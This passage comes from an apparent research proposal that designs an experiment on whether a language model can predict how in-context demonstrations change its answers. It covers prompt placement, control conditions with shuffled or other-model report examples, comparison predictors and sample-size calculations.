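The experimenter also has to choose where to put the demonstrations. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* compares four positions: the start or end of the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), and before or after the question in the user's message. If the question comes first, the model processes it exactly as it would without demonstrations, because later text cannot affect earlier hidden states. Those states might help the model recover its zero-shot answer. The main test should therefore put the demonstrations before the question. Repeating it with the order reversed would show whether the model can use the unaffected states.

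### Wording and timing

The model is asked which label it would give without the four reviews in the prompt. It then chooses between two statements, "the label would stay the same" and "the label would change", shown in random order. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* combined the same two question formats, because a named answer can be checked directly and small changes in wording can alter replies to yes-or-no questions.

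That study's standard prompt included a hint that favoured repeating the current answer. With the hint, two of the larger open models predicted a change in a median of 10.3% of film cases. The median was 32.0% without the hint and 17.6% when the prompt instead called both outcomes equally expected. The measured rate of change was 68.8%, so the hint accounted for part of the error but not most of it.

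Zeng and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. Average accuracy on their flip question was 0.756 with the standard wording, 0.771 with a paraphrase and 0.742 with a plain-text reply format. The two results are compatible because the paraphrases kept the question's meaning and did not tell the model what to expect. The proposed question includes a statement that changes and non-changes are equally common, which is true of the selected questions. Report examples therefore cannot help merely by revealing how often answers flip.

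In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, the model gave its answer and its self-report in a single reply, so that the report would be about the answer it had just given. But asking for the self-report reduced performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and by 18.4 points on the network task with both inputs. The proposal instead puts the model's most common answer into the conversation and asks about it in a follow-up message. That message also contains the report examples, so neither they nor the question can change the answer.

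In the fresh conversation, the prompt contains the review, the permitted labels and the earlier answer. It mentions that four labelled reviews came before but doesn't show them. The model can find its zero-shot answer just by answering the question without the demonstrations, so high accuracy here would show little self-knowledge. It would indicate how well the model can find that answer when the demonstrations don't interfere.

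That interference could be large. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how much the log odds of "yes" differed from their value under a prompt that left out the person's race and gender.

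| What the prompt asked for | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A decision, with race and gender stated | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The decision the model would make if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A decision based only on a redacted version, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Asking the models to imagine not knowing the information moved their answers further from the ones they gave without it. Log odds can change a lot without changing a decision, so these figures do not show how many decisions changed. The models may also have read the request as a call for fairness, a reading that would not arise with labelled reviews. Still, a redacted version in the same conversation did not reproduce the effect of actually removing the information.

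Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked what it would decide without the information, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time. A test of self-prediction must withhold such tools, or the model can run the edited prompt. The main test should also forbid written reasoning, as Binder and colleagues did, and a second version should allow it. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, reasoning changed the median gap between predicted and measured change by only 0.2 points, but this comparison covered two small Gemma models.

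### Five sets of report examples

Each report example gives a review, the model's answer with the demonstrations, its answer without them, and whether the two answers differ. Every report example is about the same four demonstrations as the test question, so 16 report examples add only 16 reviews to the prompt.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| No report examples | Neutral text of the same length | The effect of a longer prompt |
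| Correct | Eight flips and eight non-flips, measured on the model itself | – |
| Shuffled answers | The same reviews, with the outcomes reassigned at random | Format and the balance of replies |
| Another model's answers | The same reviews, with outcomes measured on a second model | Facts that hold for models in general |
| Arbitrary labels | The same reviews, labelled by a meaningless direction in the model's hidden states | Ordinary understanding of the text |

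The first condition includes neutral text because extra context can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes an attempt to make a censored Qwen model more honest by filling its prompt with truthful answers to unrelated questions. Honesty rose but began to fall at 32 examples, so the researchers used 16. They found that most of the benefit came from filling the context rather than from the content of the examples.

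When the experimenter shuffles the answers, they also change the zero-shot labels stated in the examples to match the new outcomes, so that no example contradicts itself. The second model's examples are useful only if the two models often differ, so the test should include many questions where one model's answer flips and the other's doesn't. The arbitrary-label condition requires a model with open weights and follows Singh and colleagues' relabelled control. In this condition, the model predicts the meaningless label rather than whether its answer flips.

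### Four predictors

The first predictor is the target model itself. The second is another model that gets exactly the same prompt, including the target's answer and the report examples. Both models should take a turn as the target so that a difference in general ability cancels out. The third predictor is a classifier that sees only the text, and the fourth is a dummy predictor that scores 50% by design.

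The experimenter should train the classifier twice, once on the 16 cases in the prompt and once on thousands of the unused cases. The first version has the same evidence as the model, and the second shows how well flips can be predicted from the text with more data. The experimenter can match flips and non-flips beforehand on visible features such as length and original answer, but should not pick test questions that the classifier gets wrong, because that would guarantee that the model beats it.

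The experimenter should also test whether the model's report improves the classifier's prediction, as Zhou and colleagues did. For answers that agreed with a user's suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted the suggestion's influence with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's report raised this to 0.87. But when the classifier's input also included whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91, and the report added only 0.03. Much of the report's apparent contribution was therefore information that a better-informed observer would already have had.

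### How many questions the test needs

The main comparison is between the model and the other model when both see the correct report examples. Suppose that exactly one of them is right on 30% of the questions, and that the model's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher. Then the model alone is right on 17.5% of the questions, and the other model alone is right on 12.5%. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better, so McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, excludes them.

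Let *p* be the share of questions on which exactly one is right and *d* the gap in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is

*n* = [1.96√*p* + 0.842√(*p* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

= [1.96√0.30 + 0.842√0.2975]² / 0.0025

= (1.074 + 0.459)² / 0.0025 ≈ 940

The constant 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With 940 questions, there are about 282 that only one of the two predictors gets right, and the model should get about 47 more of these right than the other predictor does. The standard error of that difference is √282, or about 17, so 47 is 2.8 standard errors. With the same *p*, detecting a gap of 15 points, similar to Binder and colleagues' result on short answers, would take only about 100 questions.

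Two features of the design increase the number of questions needed. First, each set of demonstrations is used for 20 questions, and results within a set may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.05, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,830. Second, to show that correct report examples produce the advantage, the experimenter must measure it with and without them. If the results in the two conditions are unrelated, detecting a 5-point increase in the advantage takes about 1,900 questions before the adjustment for shared demonstrations.

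Finding enough flips may take more compute than asking the questions. If 10% of candidate reviews flip, finding 470 flips requires 4,700 candidates and 282,000 short answers. Screening candidates with a few runs per prompt would reduce the number of answers, but the final label should come from new runs because some cases will pass the screening by chance.

### What each view predicts

| Comparison | The model has inner access that examples bring out | The model relies on the text and the examples | Self-prediction is a learned skill |
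|---|---|---|---|
| Correct report examples against neutral text | Clear gain | Gain only if visible features predict flips | Small gain, and a much larger one after training on thousands of outcomes |
| Correct against shuffled answers | Correct better | Correct better only if visible features predict flips | Correct slightly better |
| Another model's answers | Predictions still fit the model's own behaviour where the two models differ | Predictions move towards the other model's behaviour | Predictions move towards the other model's behaviour |
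| Arbitrary labels | Better than the text classifier, if access extends to such states | No better than the text classifier | No better than the text classifier |
| Same conversation against fresh | An advantage over the other model that is larger in the same conversation | No advantage in either | No consistent advantage in either |
| Model's reply added to the large text classifier | Improves its predictions | Adds little | Adds little unless the model has learned habits that the classifier missed |

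The design distinguishes the first view from the other two better than it distinguishes those two from each other. Under both of those views, an observer with the same information should do as well as the model. They differ mainly in how much a larger record of outcomes should help, and the experimenter can test that only by adding a training condition.

### Results that would remain ambiguous

If every condition scores near 50%, the model may have no usable signal, or sixteen examples may be too few to teach it which signal to report. Higher accuracy in the fresh conversation than in the original would narrow the possible explanations, because it would mean the model can simulate its zero-shot answer but the demonstrations interfere.

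If shuffled examples helped as much as correct ones, that would suggest, but not prove, that the model learned only the format. Min and colleagues found that random labels in demonstrations did little harm, so a model with access to its own internal workings might need the examples only to identify the task. Failure on arbitrary labels would also be ambiguous, as it was in Singh and colleagues' control.

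If the prompt contains another model's answers as examples without labelling them as such, a shift towards that model's behaviour is hard to interpret, because relying on the examples would be reasonable. If the examples are labelled, a model that ignores them may only be following the label.

The model could clearly outperform the other model by being better at simulating its own zero-shot answer, without detecting how the demonstrations influenced it. An equally large advantage in the fresh conversation, where the model never processed the demonstrations, would support that explanation. A larger advantage in the original conversation would suggest that the model detected their influence, but it might also be better than the other model at ignoring the demonstrations. An experimenter would have to alter the hidden states directly to distinguish these two explanations.
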